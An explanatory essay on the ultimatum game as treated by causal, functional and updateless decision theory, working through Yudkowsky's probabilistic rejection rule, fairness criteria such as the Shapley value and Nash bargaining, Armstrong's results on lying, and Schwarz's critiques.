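# The Ultimatum Game in Functional and Updateless Decision Theory, and Yudkowsky's Probabilistic Rejection Rule

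## Deciding by policy: the responder's choice in causal, functional and updateless decision theory

In the ultimatum game, two players have one chance to divide a sum of money. The proposer offers a split, which the responder accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, both take the shares the proposer named. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Across many experiments, people have often refused low offers. Decision theorists are interested in the game because it is one of the simplest cases in which a player might do better by being the sort of player who turns money down.

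Here the sum is $10, the proposer may offer any whole number of dollars from $1 to $9, and the players meet only once, with no reputation to protect. Each wants as much money as possible and does not care what the other gets. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, compares this set-up to a more familiar bargain, the sale of a used car in a town with one seller and one buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so a sale at any price in between creates $3,000 of value for the two to share. A buyer who credibly refuses to pay more than $5,300 is offering the seller at most $300 of that value, in effect $1 out of $10.

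### Why the standard responder takes $1

The textbook solution uses backward induction, which means solving a game from its last move to its first. The responder moves last and accepts an offer of $1, because refusing would leave them with $0. The same reasoning favours accepting any higher offer. The proposer can predict this and keeps whatever part of the $10 they don't offer, so they offer the minimum of $1 and keep $9.

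Other pairs of plans are stable in a weaker sense. Suppose the responder plans to refuse anything below $5 and the proposer plans to offer $5. The proposer would get nothing by offering less and would keep less by offering more, and the responder cannot get more than $5 while the offer is fixed. Neither gains by changing plans alone, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. There is a similar equilibrium for every amount from $1 to $9. Backward induction removes all but the lowest, because a responder who was offered $4 would do better to take it, whatever the plan had been. The textbook answer therefore depends on the responder deciding afresh after the offer arrives.

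Causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should choose the act with the best causal consequences from here on, has that feature, because refusing cannot cause the proposer to have offered more. A responder who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) accepts too. EDT is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news given what one already knows. Before the offer is made, it would be good news to learn that one is known to refuse low offers. But Yudkowsky points out that once $1 is on the table, refusing no longer bears on what the offer will be, and the only news in it is the loss of a dollar.

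The formulas in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) show that agents using EDT and CDT both condition on everything they have observed, which for the responder includes the offer. An EDT agent treats its own act as evidence, while a CDT agent treats it as an intervention that changes only what lies causally downstream.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

A story from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how this can leave an agent worse off. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver will take the traveller to the city only in return for $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the payment, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, dying is equivalent to losing $1,000,000.

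Once in the city, a traveller who follows CDT won't pay, because they have nothing further to gain by it. A traveller who follows EDT won't pay either, because paying would only be bad news: they would be $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this while still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there. If the driver is wrong 1% of the time in each direction, a traveller who would pay can expect 99% of $999,000, or $989,010, compared with dying, while one who would not pay can expect 1% of $1,000,000, or $10,000.

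Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT) as the remedy. It says an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither causes the other to do so, and it makes no sense to imagine the correct answer changing on one but not the other. A good enough prediction of a decision is linked to the decision in the same way. Under FDT, a traveller in the city who imagines not paying must also imagine that the driver predicted this, in which case the traveller would be dead, so the traveller pays.

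Wei Dai had earlier proposed a similar approach in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which describes an algorithm that picks its output by evaluating how the world as a whole would go if it returned that output. The algorithm does not first discard the possibilities that its observations rule out. This approach became updateless decision theory (UDT), the view that one should follow the policy that looks best before taking one's observations into account. A policy gives a response, possibly a random one, to every situation that might arise, which in this game means every offer. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), describe FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory. Yudkowsky calls the whole family logical decision theory (LDT), and the entry *Logical decision theories* on the forum LessWrong gives its motto: "Decide as though you determine the logical output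 of your decision algorithm."

Not everyone accepts this diagnosis. The critical essay *On Functional Decision Theory* considers a puzzle with the same structure as the hitchhiker's. An agent can see $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in another, which a predictor filled only if it expected the agent to leave the first behind. The essay holds that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though almost everyone who leaves the $1,000 gets rich. On this view, it is a mistake to measure the rationality of a choice by how well people disposed to make it tend to fare. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists accept the consequence that a rational agent would pay to bind its later self and then regret the binding. The disagreement is about what "rational" should mean, and the hitchhiker alone probably cannot settle it. Both sides can agree that when others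 predict a player well, the player's disposition affects what those others do.

For the responder, refusing $1 is like paying the driver in Parfit's story. It is a small loss at the end that leads to better treatment at the start if the other player foresees it. An important difference is that Parfit's story fixes the price at $1,000, whereas the players of the ultimatum game have to find one.

### The policy formula

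Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, an explanatory article on the same family of theories, gives a rule for an LDT agent that comes to two steps:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{o} P(Q = \pi \,\triangleright\, o)\, u(o), \qquad Q(s) = \pi^{*}(s)$$

*Q* is the agent's decision algorithm, meaning the whole calculation now running, and *s* is what the agent observes, which for the responder is the offer. The symbol π stands for any available policy, *o* for any possible outcome, and *u*(*o*) for the utility of that outcome, which in this game is just the responder's money. "*Q* = π" is the proposition that the algorithm's output is, as a matter of logic, the policy π. The triangle marks a supposition, so *P*(*Q* = π ▷ *o*) is the probability of *o* if that proposition holds. The sum is the expected utility of a policy, and "arg max" picks the policy with the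 highest expected utility, which is called π*.

The order of operations distinguishes this from CDT and EDT. The agent first finds the best policy without reference to the offer, then applies that policy to the offer *s* to get its response. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes UDT in the same two steps, computing the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs and then applying the best mapping to the input received.

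With nine possible offers and two responses to each, the responder has 512 deterministic policies. Suppose the proposer predicts the responder's policy perfectly and then makes the offer that leaves the proposer with the most. A few of these policies are enough to show the result.

| Responder's policy | Proposer's best offer | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every offer | $1 | $9 | $1 |
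| Refuse below $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Refuse below $9 | $9 | $1 | $9 |
| Refuse every offer | Any | $0 | $0 |

Backward induction never gets to compare these rows, because it holds the offer fixed and asks only about the response to it.

Nobody has a general method for evaluating the triangle in the formula, which requires working out what would follow if an algorithm had an output that it logically does not have. Yudkowsky and Soares call the related task of discovering these logical dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. In the ultimatum game, the difficulty is easy to set aside as long as the problem stipulates that one player predicts the other, but it returns when both players are predicting at once.

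### Choosing an act or a policy once the offer is known

In the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares use in their paper, an agent that has seen an observation chooses its procedure's output for that observation only, not a whole policy. They explain in a footnote that they prefer a version that selects a policy and then applies it, but that they left it out for ease of exposition because they believe it makes a difference only in dilemmas with several agents. The ultimatum game has two agents, so the distinction could matter here.

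A responder of the act-choosing kind who sees an offer of $1 does not treat the offer as settled. The responder imagines the procedure returning "refuse" when given "$1", with its answers to the other eight offers left as the responder believes them to be. If the responder expects to accept $2, then a proposer who predicts both answers would have offered $2, so refusing $1 looks better than accepting it. A responder who has already seen a low offer can therefore have reason to refuse it under either version, because the reason comes from declining to update on the offer, which does not require selecting a whole policy.

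Choosing answers one at a time can still leave the responder with a low payoff, however. Suppose the responder expects to accept $1 and refuse everything higher. Refusing $1 as well would leave no acceptable offer and a payoff of $0. Accepting $5 as well would change nothing, because the proposer would still rather offer $1. No single change helps, so the responder stays at $1, although refusing everything below $9 would earn $9. The case is contrived, but it shows why later work on UDT moved to policies. The post *UDT1.01* (2024) treats the versions of an agent in different situations as players in a game who share a goal, and notes that each player can be doing its best given what the others do while the group does badly.

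*FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives an example with more agents. A thousand identical agents, numbered 1 to 1,000, each know their own number. If at least one pays $1 to volunteer, everyone who did not volunteer receives $1 million, and volunteers receive nothing. The writer suspects that agents choosing act by act would behave like CDT agents and never volunteer. Agents choosing a policy would all settle on the same one, such as "number 1 volunteers", provided they break ties in the same way, and 999 of them would receive $1 million.

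Two of the post's remarks also apply to the ultimatum game. First, the FDT agents in the post's problem disregard fairness. They maximise the total across the numbers they might have had, even though number 1 does worse as a result. Second, an agent who already knows its number, and knows that the tie will go against it, has no reason to become an FDT agent at that point. A CDT responder who has been offered $1 is in much the same position. Policy reasoning justifies a refusal to a responder who already decides by policy, but it gives a CDT responder no causal reason to start doing so after the offer.

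### Three pairings of players

A policy's payoff depends on the other player. LDT does not make a player generous, and an LDT proposer facing a CDT responder gets the textbook result, offering $1, which the responder accepts. Yudkowsky describes a proposer that looks first for a proof that some action yields $10, then for a proof that some action yields $9, and finds that the responder will accept $1.

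Now suppose the roles are reversed, and a CDT proposer can predict an LDT responder. The proposer simulates the response to every offer from $1 to $9 and finds that the responder refuses anything below $9. It treats this as a fixed fact about the environment, so it offers $9 and keeps $1 rather than nothing. The responder selected that policy because it leads to the most money, as in the third row of the table.

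Arbital claims only that the proposer must think it sufficiently probable that the responder is an LDT agent. Let *r* be the probability that the responder refuses everything below $9, and suppose that otherwise the responder accepts anything. Offering $1 then earns the proposer $9 × (1 − *r*) on average, while offering $9 earns a sure $1, so the high offer is better only if *r* exceeds 8/9. If the suspected policy is instead to refuse everything below $5, the proposer should offer $5 as soon as *r* exceeds 4/9. A greedy policy therefore works only if the proposer is much more confident that the responder holds it than a moderate policy requires. The argument fails if the proposer's offer does not depend on the responder. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* imagines a machine that always offers 5%, and observes that even an updateless responder should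 take it.

The hard case is two LDT players who can each predict the other. A common summary of LDT is "do what you would have precommitted to do". The responder would have liked to precommit to refusing anything below $9, and the proposer to offering $1 whatever happens. If both act on these wishes, both get nothing. The summary does not settle which of them should yield, since neither has an obvious way to commit "logically first", as Yudkowsky puts it. A proposer who sees the responder rewrite itself to accept only $9 must not give in, because a responder who foresaw that would have good reason to rewrite itself. The eight equilibria that backward induction had removed are therefore possible again, and the players have no agreed way to choose among all nine.

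Yudkowsky says that no one has derived a formal solution from scratch in any plausible system. Arbital's article adds that the formula gives a bad result against a sufficiently clever opponent. If the opponent predicts the agent's choice of policy and punishes every policy except surrender, the formula selects surrender because it scores best. The article treats this as a defect in the formula as written and says that giving in goes against the spirit of LDT, but it does not derive the better behaviour.

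Symmetry between the players does not by itself favour an even split. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* argues that the other player has probably made much the same precommitments, so extreme demands in both roles would collide, and one should therefore commit to offering half as proposer and to refusing less than half as responder. The point about collision seems right, since a player who demands nearly everything in both roles will get nothing from a copy of itself. But if the same algorithm is equally likely to be in either role, every split that both sides will accept gives it the same average payoff. If it always offers $1 and always accepts $1, it gets $9 as proposer and $1 as responder, an average of $5. If it always offers and accepts $5, it also averages $5. A player for whom each extra dollar matters less than the last would prefer the even split, but that preference comes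 from its utility function and not from choosing by policy. A commenter on the post makes the related point that if a single algorithm controls both players and its utility function favours an 80/20 division, it will choose 80/20.

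## Choosing a fair split and the probability of accepting less

Two players who both decide by policy can agree on any of nine splits, and the policy formula does not determine which. Yudkowsky's proposal adds each player's own idea of the fair split, and the responder's chance of accepting depends on how far the offer falls short of what the responder considers fair.

### Where the fair split comes from

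A fair split is harder to identify in utility, which the players are trying to maximise, than in dollars, where $5 each looks like the obvious answer. A utility function represents only a player's preferences among gambles, so multiplying all its values by ten, or adding a hundred to each, changes none of the player's choices. "Equal utility" for two players therefore has no meaning until someone picks a scale for each of them, and no scale is the correct one. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) deals with this by assuming a "magical" solution, N, that supplies the fair outcome. He hoped that working out how agents should use N would suggest what N should be.

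A commenter on that post suggested choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over what they would get without a deal. Economists call this the Nash bargaining solution. Rescaling one player's utility multiplies every product by the same number, so the same outcome still has the largest product. If both players value every dollar equally and the proposer keeps *k* dollars, the product is *k* × (10 − *k*), which is largest at $5. The commenter called this the only reasonable function that does not depend on scale. But squaring the proposer's gain before multiplying also gives a result that does not depend on scale, and the proposer would then get about $6.67. Getting $5 also requires assuming that the players should be treated alike.

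Yudkowsky offers the Shapley value as a reason for thinking $5 fair. It credits each player with what they add by joining a project, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join. Neither player can earn anything alone, so the first to join adds nothing and the second adds $10, and each averages $5. The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies a certain list of axioms, but a player may reject them. A commenter on *Review planecrash*, an essay about a long work of online fiction that Yudkowsky co-wrote, calls one axiom artificial and notes that dropping it allows other solutions. The commenter adds that an unusual notion of fairness can't expose a player to a series of bets that guarantees a loss, as incoherent probabilities can. The Nash solution also gives $5, but this isn't strong independent support, because the series of posts that includes *Less Threat-Dependent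 Bargaining Solutions??* shows that the Nash solution and the Shapley value are special cases of each other.

The story *Planecrash* includes a harder case. Pairs of children solve a puzzle and then divide 12 "jellychips", but sometimes one child must work much harder than the other. One child suggests that they each rate their own effort and divide the chips in that ratio, which works only if everyone is honest. A commenter on the review gives an example in which one child would need 3 chips to make up for their effort and the other would need 1. The gain from cooperating is 12 − 4 = 8 chips, and the Shapley value gives each child 4 of those, so the harder worker should receive 7 chips and the other 5. Dividing in proportion to effort would give them 9 and 3, for net gains of 6 and 2, while an equal division would give the harder worker a net gain of only 3 and the other 5.

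A child who did not know about the difference in effort might reasonably think a 7:5 split was unfair. In *Planecrash*, the children keep playing until they refuse fewer offers, as they come to share an idea of what is fair. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) extends Yudkowsky's rule to other games. A commenter on that post asks whether revising one's idea of fairness after frequent refusals makes one exploitable again, but also worries that without revision, the losses in complicated real bargains could be almost as bad as those from never giving in.

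Samin replies that revision makes sense for children who are learning how much effort different tasks take, but that an adult bargaining with aliens probably shouldn't revise, and certainly not towards anything asymmetric. The two cases seem to differ in what the responder has learned. The effort a task takes is relevant to what is fair, whereas the other player can produce a disagreement at will. Suppose a responder lowers what they consider their fair share from $5 to $4 after one refusal. The refusal costs the proposer the $5 a fair offer would have earned, but the proposer then gets $6 instead of $5 in every later game, and so profits from the disagreement after more than five further games.

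### From outright refusal to a probability

Yudkowsky's 2013 post uses a four-round prisoner's dilemma between two players who can read each other's source code. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they both cooperate and 2 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Cooperating in every round earns them (12, 12), which Yudkowsky assumes is fair, and defecting in every round earns them (8, 8).

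Suppose the second player will accept only a deal in which they defect once and the first player always cooperates, for a result of (9, 14). Both (12, 12) and (9, 14) lie on the Pareto boundary, the set of outcomes in which neither player can do better unless the other does worse. The first player would get one point more by accepting than with no deal. Yudkowsky thinks the first player should obviously refuse, because otherwise anyone who could read their code would offer only this deal. He calls being willing to accept it exploitable, meaning that someone can gain by offering less than the fair split.

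Yudkowsky proposed a way to accept some unfair bargains safely, which he thought might be new. Suppose the second player sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair. Accepting that split would reward the second player for this belief, since full cooperation would give them only 12. Accepting (10, 11) would not reward it, because they would get only 11, but both players would still do better than at (8, 8). A player can therefore prepare a series of acceptable outcomes, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), each less fair than the one before and also worse for the other player.

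In the ultimatum game, the responder has no such outcomes to choose from and can only accept a split that adds up to $10 or leave both players with nothing. But the responder can randomise, accepting an unfair offer only some of the time, which lowers what the proposer can expect from it. A commenter on the 2013 post suggested this approach, accepting (11, 13) with a probability of 80% and otherwise falling back on (8, 8). The second player then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as from the fair outcome, and the first expects 10.4. When someone objected that the second player loses nothing by being unfair, the commenter replied that the probability could be set a little lower.

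Yudkowsky's 2016 article applies the idea to the ultimatum game and gives a formula for every offer. *Planecrash* has a simpler version, which Samin takes as a starting point. If 6:6 is fair, a child offered a 7:5 split should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7, and a child offered 8:4 should accept with a probability somewhat further below 6/8. According to the story, the child should accept this often because the low offer may be an honest mistake, and a refusal under this rule is not retaliation.

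### The acceptance curve

If the proposer keeps *k* dollars and the responder accepts with probability *p*, the proposer expects *pk* dollars. A fair offer would bring the proposer $5, so an unfair offer is worse for them only if *pk* < 5, which gives the bound *p* < 5/*k*.

This assumes that a refusal leaves the proposer with nothing. More generally, the bound is the proposer's gain from a fair deal divided by their gain from the proposed one, both measured against what they get without a deal. The 80% above is (12 − 8)/(13 − 8). Costs also matter if a refusal would avoid them. Suppose the harder-working child proposes to keep 9 chips when 7 would be fair. If the work is already done, a refusal can't recover its cost, and the other child should accept with a probability below 7/9. If the work would begin only after an agreement, a refusal would save the proposer 3 chips of effort, and the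 bound falls to 4/6. Yudkowsky warned in 2013 that the other side's alternatives matter too. Selling someone half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price doesn't deter them if they can get the same offer elsewhere.

An acceptance curve gives the responder's probability of accepting as a function of the offer. Yudkowsky suggests accepting any offer of $5 or more, and accepting a lower offer of *q* dollars with probability

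$$p = \left(\frac{5}{10-q}\right)^{1.01}$$

Multiplying by the 10 − *q* dollars that the proposer keeps gives the proposer's expected take:

$$(10-q)\left(\frac{5}{10-q}\right)^{1.01} = 5\left(\frac{5}{10-q}\right)^{0.01}$$

For any offer below $5, the fraction in brackets is less than 1 and shrinks as the offer falls. The proposer's expected take is therefore below $5 and falls very slowly as the offer gets worse.

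| Offer | Probability of accepting | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Expected loss to the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 |
| $4 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 | $1.68 |
| $3 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 | $2.88 |
| $2 | 62.2% | $4.98 | $1.24 | $3.78 |
| $1 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 | $4.48 |

Almost all of the loss falls on the responder. Compared with a fair split, an offer of $4 costs the responder $1.67 and the proposer about one cent. The curve is meant only to ensure that the proposer gains nothing from a low offer, not to make the two players' payoffs equal.

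The responder could instead use a fixed threshold and refuse every offer below $5. A proposer who predicts the responder perfectly and cares only about money will offer $5 under either policy, but the results differ when the players honestly disagree about what is fair. If the proposer thinks $4.99 is fair and offers it, a responder with the fixed threshold refuses and both players get nothing, while a responder who follows the probability curve accepts 99.8% of the time.

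The threshold does have an advantage when the proposer predicts badly. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objects that a probabilistic rule cannot bring higher offers than a fixed threshold and gives an over-optimistic proposer an excuse to offer too little. An offer of $4 becomes profitable for a proposer who believes the chance of acceptance is above 83.3%. The true chance is 83.2%, so even a slight overestimate can remove the deterrent.

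Another reader, responding to Samin, had independently thought of accepting with a probability equal to the share offered, or *q*/10. This is also unexploitable, because the proposer does best by offering $5. But the responder would refuse half of all even splits, leaving each player with an expected $2.50. Samin points out that the responder would also accept $4 only 40% of the time and $1 only 10%, when about 83% and 55% would be safe. If the probability were doubled to *q*/5 for offers up to $5, the responder would always accept an even split and still penalize lower offers steeply. The proposer would expect $4.80 from offering $4 and $4.20 from offering $3.

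All of these policies rely on a refusal being final. If the proposer can come back with a better offer, and the responder treats each offer separately, the proposer can start very low and work upwards. Refusing every later offer below $5 does not solve the problem. In Samin's example, a proposer first tries to keep $9, succeeds half the time, and otherwise offers $5, for an average of $7. Samin proposes rejecting the opening offers outright, explaining the policy, and randomising only over a last offer. The commenter who raised the problem was not convinced, because people sometimes improve an offer after learning something new, and a responder often can't tell this from a tactic.

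### When some responders are lenient

A proposer may not know which responder they are facing. Yudkowsky imagines that most responders accept $3 with a probability of 70%, which gives the proposer an expected $4.90, while a few "doves" accept it 90% of the time, which gives the proposer $6.30. If a fraction *x* of responders are doves, offering $3 beats offering $5 when

$$6.30x + 4.90(1-x) > 5$$

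This holds when *x* exceeds 1/14, or about 7%. The stricter responders then receive low offers because of the doves, even though a proposer who can recognise their policy cannot exploit it.

Yudkowsky's own curve is more fragile. It gives the proposer $4.98 from an offer of $3, so low offers pay better than fair ones once doves make up about 1.3% of responders. In the comments on his 2013 post, he says the slope has to be steep enough that a few such agents don't make it worthwhile for others to skew their idea of fairness.

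Making the curve steeper can cost responders little. If a tenth of responders are doves, the others need to accept $3 slightly less than 69.4% of the time to make offering it unprofitable, compared with 71.2% on the original curve. Changing the exponent from 1.01 to 1.1 would be enough, and would cost a responder who is offered $3 about six cents on average. If half are doves, the others must accept $3 less than 53% of the time. If more than about 79% are doves, offering $3 stays profitable even if everyone else always refuses.

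### A responder who demands too much

The proposer can face the same problem when a responder accepts nothing less than $9. Yudkowsky says the proposer could offer $5, which the responder will refuse, or could offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. Because the responder refuses the $1, they expect $4.50 from the second option, less than the $5 they could have had by accepting a fair offer. Their expected payoff stays below $5 as long as the probability of offering $9 is below 5/9, or about 56%.

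If both players follow such policies, neither gains by raising or lowering their idea of a fair share. Yudkowsky therefore compares the fair split to a Schelling point, a solution that people settle on because each expects the others to.

Suppose two such players disagree slightly about what is fair. The responder thinks each should get $5, but the proposer thinks the fair split is $6 for themselves and $4 for the responder. The proposer could offer $5 about 40% of the time and $4 otherwise. If the responder follows Yudkowsky's curve, the responder averages just under $4 and the proposer just under $5. Each gets slightly less than the other thinks they deserve, and together they lose about $1 on average.

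### Armstrong's alternative and the cost of honesty

In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong proposed dropping the "slightly less". Each player names the outcome they consider fair and receives the share the other named for them. If one player names (12, 12) and the other (11, 13), the result is (11, 12), which is better for both than Yudkowsky's (10, 11). Players can't gain by exaggerating their own fair share, because what they name doesn't affect their own payoff.

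A commenter replied that this also gives players no reason to treat each other well. A player who is slightly spiteful, or who breaks ties by choosing whatever is worst for the other person, could assign them nothing without losing anything. Armstrong agreed that players could use this power to make threats, especially if they can negotiate, but he thought every system had that weakness. In the ultimatum game, the equivalent change is to set the exponent on the acceptance curve to exactly 1. The proposer then expects $5 whether they offer $5 or $1, and a single dove among the responders is enough to make $1 the better offer. Yudkowsky's small penalty makes the fair offer better. The same commenter expected that players who could read each other's decision procedures perfectly would need less and less of a penalty, and would end up close to Armstrong's solution.

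Both proposals produce outcomes off the Pareto boundary whenever the players disagree. Armstrong's *In the Pareto world liars prosper* proves that a procedure that always stays on the boundary gives players a reason to lie in some situations. The result covers any procedure that asks two players for their utilities, selects an outcome (possibly a lottery), and treats the players alike when the options are symmetric. The proof uses two sets of options, with utilities written as (*x*, *y*).

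The first set is (0, 1), (0.95, 0.95), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.55). By symmetry, the procedure must choose (0.95, 0.95). Suppose player *y* falsely claims that this option is worth only 0.4 to them. For the lie not to benefit *y*, the procedure must choose the same option, now reported as (0.95, 0.4), or (1, 0), or a lottery between them. The only other outcomes on the reported boundary are lotteries with some chance of (0, 1), and those are really worth more than 0.95 to *y*.

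The second set is (0, 1), (0.55, 0.55), (1, 0), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), from which the procedure must choose (0.55, 0.55). Player *x* can lie by reporting (0.4, 0.6) as (0.6, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) as (0.95, 0.4). The reported options are then the same as after *y*'s lie, so the procedure must give the same answer. But every outcome that keeps *y* from gaining by lying is really worth at least 0.6 to *x*, who would have got 0.55 by being honest, so one of the two lies must benefit the player who tells it.

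This proves only that profitable lies exist. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows that the gains from lying can be very large. Under the Nash bargaining solution, a player who knows everyone's preferences can obtain any single option that both players prefer to no deal, by pretending to prefer no deal to every other option. Armstrong's *Lying in negotiations* adds that the only procedures immune to lying seem to be variants of letting a randomly chosen player decide, which sacrifices much of the gain from trade.

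Yudkowsky proposed the acceptance curve in response to Armstrong's proof, treating a false claim about what is fair as the counterpart of a false claim about utilities. He wanted to remove the incentive to make such claims while staying as near the Pareto boundary as possible. The protection is incomplete because the responder still has to decide what is fair. If the child whose work cost 3 chips persuades the other that it cost 5, the apparent gain falls to 6 chips and an 8:4 split looks fair, so the other child will accept it every time.

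### More than two players

A commenter on the 2013 post asked whether, in a larger group, some players should be allowed to do better than is fair at the expense of others. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalises the rule by giving each player a "fair set" of all outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited. The group then picks an outcome that is in everyone's fair set, such that no other outcome in all the sets would make one player better off without making another worse off. Players judge only whether they themselves are being exploited, and may be happy to exploit others.

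The method works only if the fair sets overlap. The post proves that they do if each player always has some acceptable response to whatever the others are doing, and if those responses satisfy a continuity condition. In one example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma would each get 1 from full cooperation, but each thinks it would be fair to get 1.1 and for the other to get 0.8. Each also lowers the other's fair payoff by 0.1 for every unit by which their own payoff falls short of 1.1. The best outcome acceptable to both gives each about 0.77, slightly less than the 0.8 from Armstrong's solution. In other cases, the overlap contains several outcomes that are equally hard to improve on, and the method picks among them arbitrarily.

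## Judging whether a refusal is spite, a threat or neither

A responder who follows the acceptance curve turns down an offer of $4 about 17% of the time, and each refusal costs the responder $4 and the proposer $6. A critic could call this irrational, since the responder wants money and is giving it up. A critic could also call it spiteful, or a threat, which would be awkward for a family of theories whose supporters usually advise ignoring threats. These charges need separate answers, but a good defence against one can concede another.

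### Refusing money that is already on the table

A causal theorist would take the $4, because refusing cannot raise an offer already made. Following Yudkowsky's rule instead costs the responder 67 cents on average.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same point about blackmail in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin them if exposed, and can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer predicts very reliably, but not perfectly, who will pay, so even someone who would refuse can be blackmailed. The victim is certain never to face a similar choice again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because the blackmail has already happened: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." A CDT responder who receives a low offer could likewise say that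 a fair offer isn't on the table.

Supporters of FDT answer that their agents end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay do far better. FDT agents do better only if one also counts the blackmail they never face. Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to count this when it results from an agent's own dispositions, and that an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime would want to count it. But the engineer's choice of agent would depend on its environment, since someone might set out to punish FDT agents and reward CDT agents. That contest would be rigged by the standard in Arbital's article, because it rewards agents for how they decide rather than for what they do. The ultimatum game isn't rigged in this way, because the proposer cares only whether the responder will take the money.

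Another of Schwarz's examples involves no punishment. A person knows that having children would make them miserable, but is glad to exist, and believes that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the person might never have been born, so FDT recommends having children. FDT agents in this situation have worse lives than CDT agents. This happens because FDT treats the person's choice as settling the father's too. A responder's case for refusing low offers doesn't need that step, only a proposer who predicts this particular responder.

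Economists use the phrase "useful irrationality" for bargainers who gain from a reputation for turning money down. In Arbital's article, Yudkowsky rejects the phrase: "If a choice pattern is useful, it's not irrational!" He adds that if refusing $1 were only a useful tantrum, the responder might as easily throw one over $9 as over $5. Treating refusal as rational at least raises the question of where a rational player would stop.

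The main argument is that a CDT agent is inconsistent over time. Before a predictor fills the boxes in the two-box puzzle, a CDT agent would pay $10 for a gunman to stand by and threaten to shoot it if it took both. After the predictor had left, the same agent would pay another $10 to make the gunman go away. An LDT agent pays neither fee, because it never wants its later self to choose differently. Arbital compares the CDT agent to someone who pays a dollar to throw a switch and another dollar to throw it back.

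The ultimatum game has an equivalent. Before the offer, a CDT responder would pay up to $4 for a machine that visibly refused anything below $5, because the machine would raise the offer from $1 to $5. If the proposer offered $4 anyway, the responder would pay up to $4 to switch the machine off.

A causal theorist can deny that this is inconsistent. The responder wants as much money as possible both when buying the machine, which affects the offer, and when switching it off, which affects only whether the responder gets the $4. The causal theorist assumes that a rational agent compares its options while holding fixed whatever it can no longer causally affect. Yudkowsky's argument depends on a different assumption, that a rational agent sticks to a good plan when something happens that the plan already allowed for.

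Arbital's article defends the second assumption by denying that there are facts about the choices an agent does not make. Those alternatives exist only in the agent's imagination, so the agent may imagine them in whatever way makes it richest, as long as it is right about the choice it does make. Schwarz doubts that anyone can imagine a choice this way when it is logically impossible, because in ordinary mathematics everything follows from a falsehood. Refusing $1 would then both have brought an offer of $5 and not have brought one. Schwarz asks why FDT doesn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this", which is an ordinary claim that could be true. That might repair the theory without ending the dispute. Schwarz seems right that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

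### Refusing out of spite

Acting from spite means accepting a loss in order to make someone else lose. Schwarz points out that CDT agents can get the benefits of refusing if they have different desires. A blackmail victim who is proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to paying will rationally refuse, and blackmailers will rarely bother them. Similarly, a CDT responder who would give up $4 to stop the proposer from keeping $6 is rational to refuse. On this account the refusal is rational but spiteful. The account also gives the responder a threshold for refusing, rather than a probability of refusing that varies with the offer. Someone who prefers refusing will refuse every time, and has a reason to randomise only if they value the two options equally.

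Yudkowsky wants the responder to be neither irrational nor spiteful. In *Planecrash*, a teacher interrupts the lesson to repeat that a refusal is not retaliation. But the rule works only by lowering the proposer's expected payoff. Compared with certain acceptance, it lowers that payoff by $1.01 when the offer is $4 and by $4.03 when the offer is $1.

The size of those losses is the best evidence for the teacher's view. The proposer stood to gain $1 by offering $4 instead of $5, and $4 by offering $1. On average, the curve takes away that gain and at most three cents more. A responder who wanted to hurt the proposer would refuse every time, costing the proposer $6 or $9.

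The responder's motive would be clearer if nobody could predict the answer beforehand or learn of it afterwards. A responder who refuses only as a policy to get better offers would then accept any offer, since refusing could not bring a better one. A spiteful responder would still refuse, because the proposer would still lose. So would someone who disliked inequality enough to prefer $0 each to a split of $6 and $4.

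No experiment has quite this design, but some come close by changing what the proposer could have offered. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) found that people refuse the same offer at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. Yudkowsky cites it as showing that people are far more likely to accept $2 when they know the rules forbid the proposer to offer more. Refusing in order to raise offers is pointless in that case, whereas someone who simply hated unequal outcomes would refuse as before. Yudkowsky therefore sees this as suggesting that people behave like algorithms that know other algorithms are reasoning about them.

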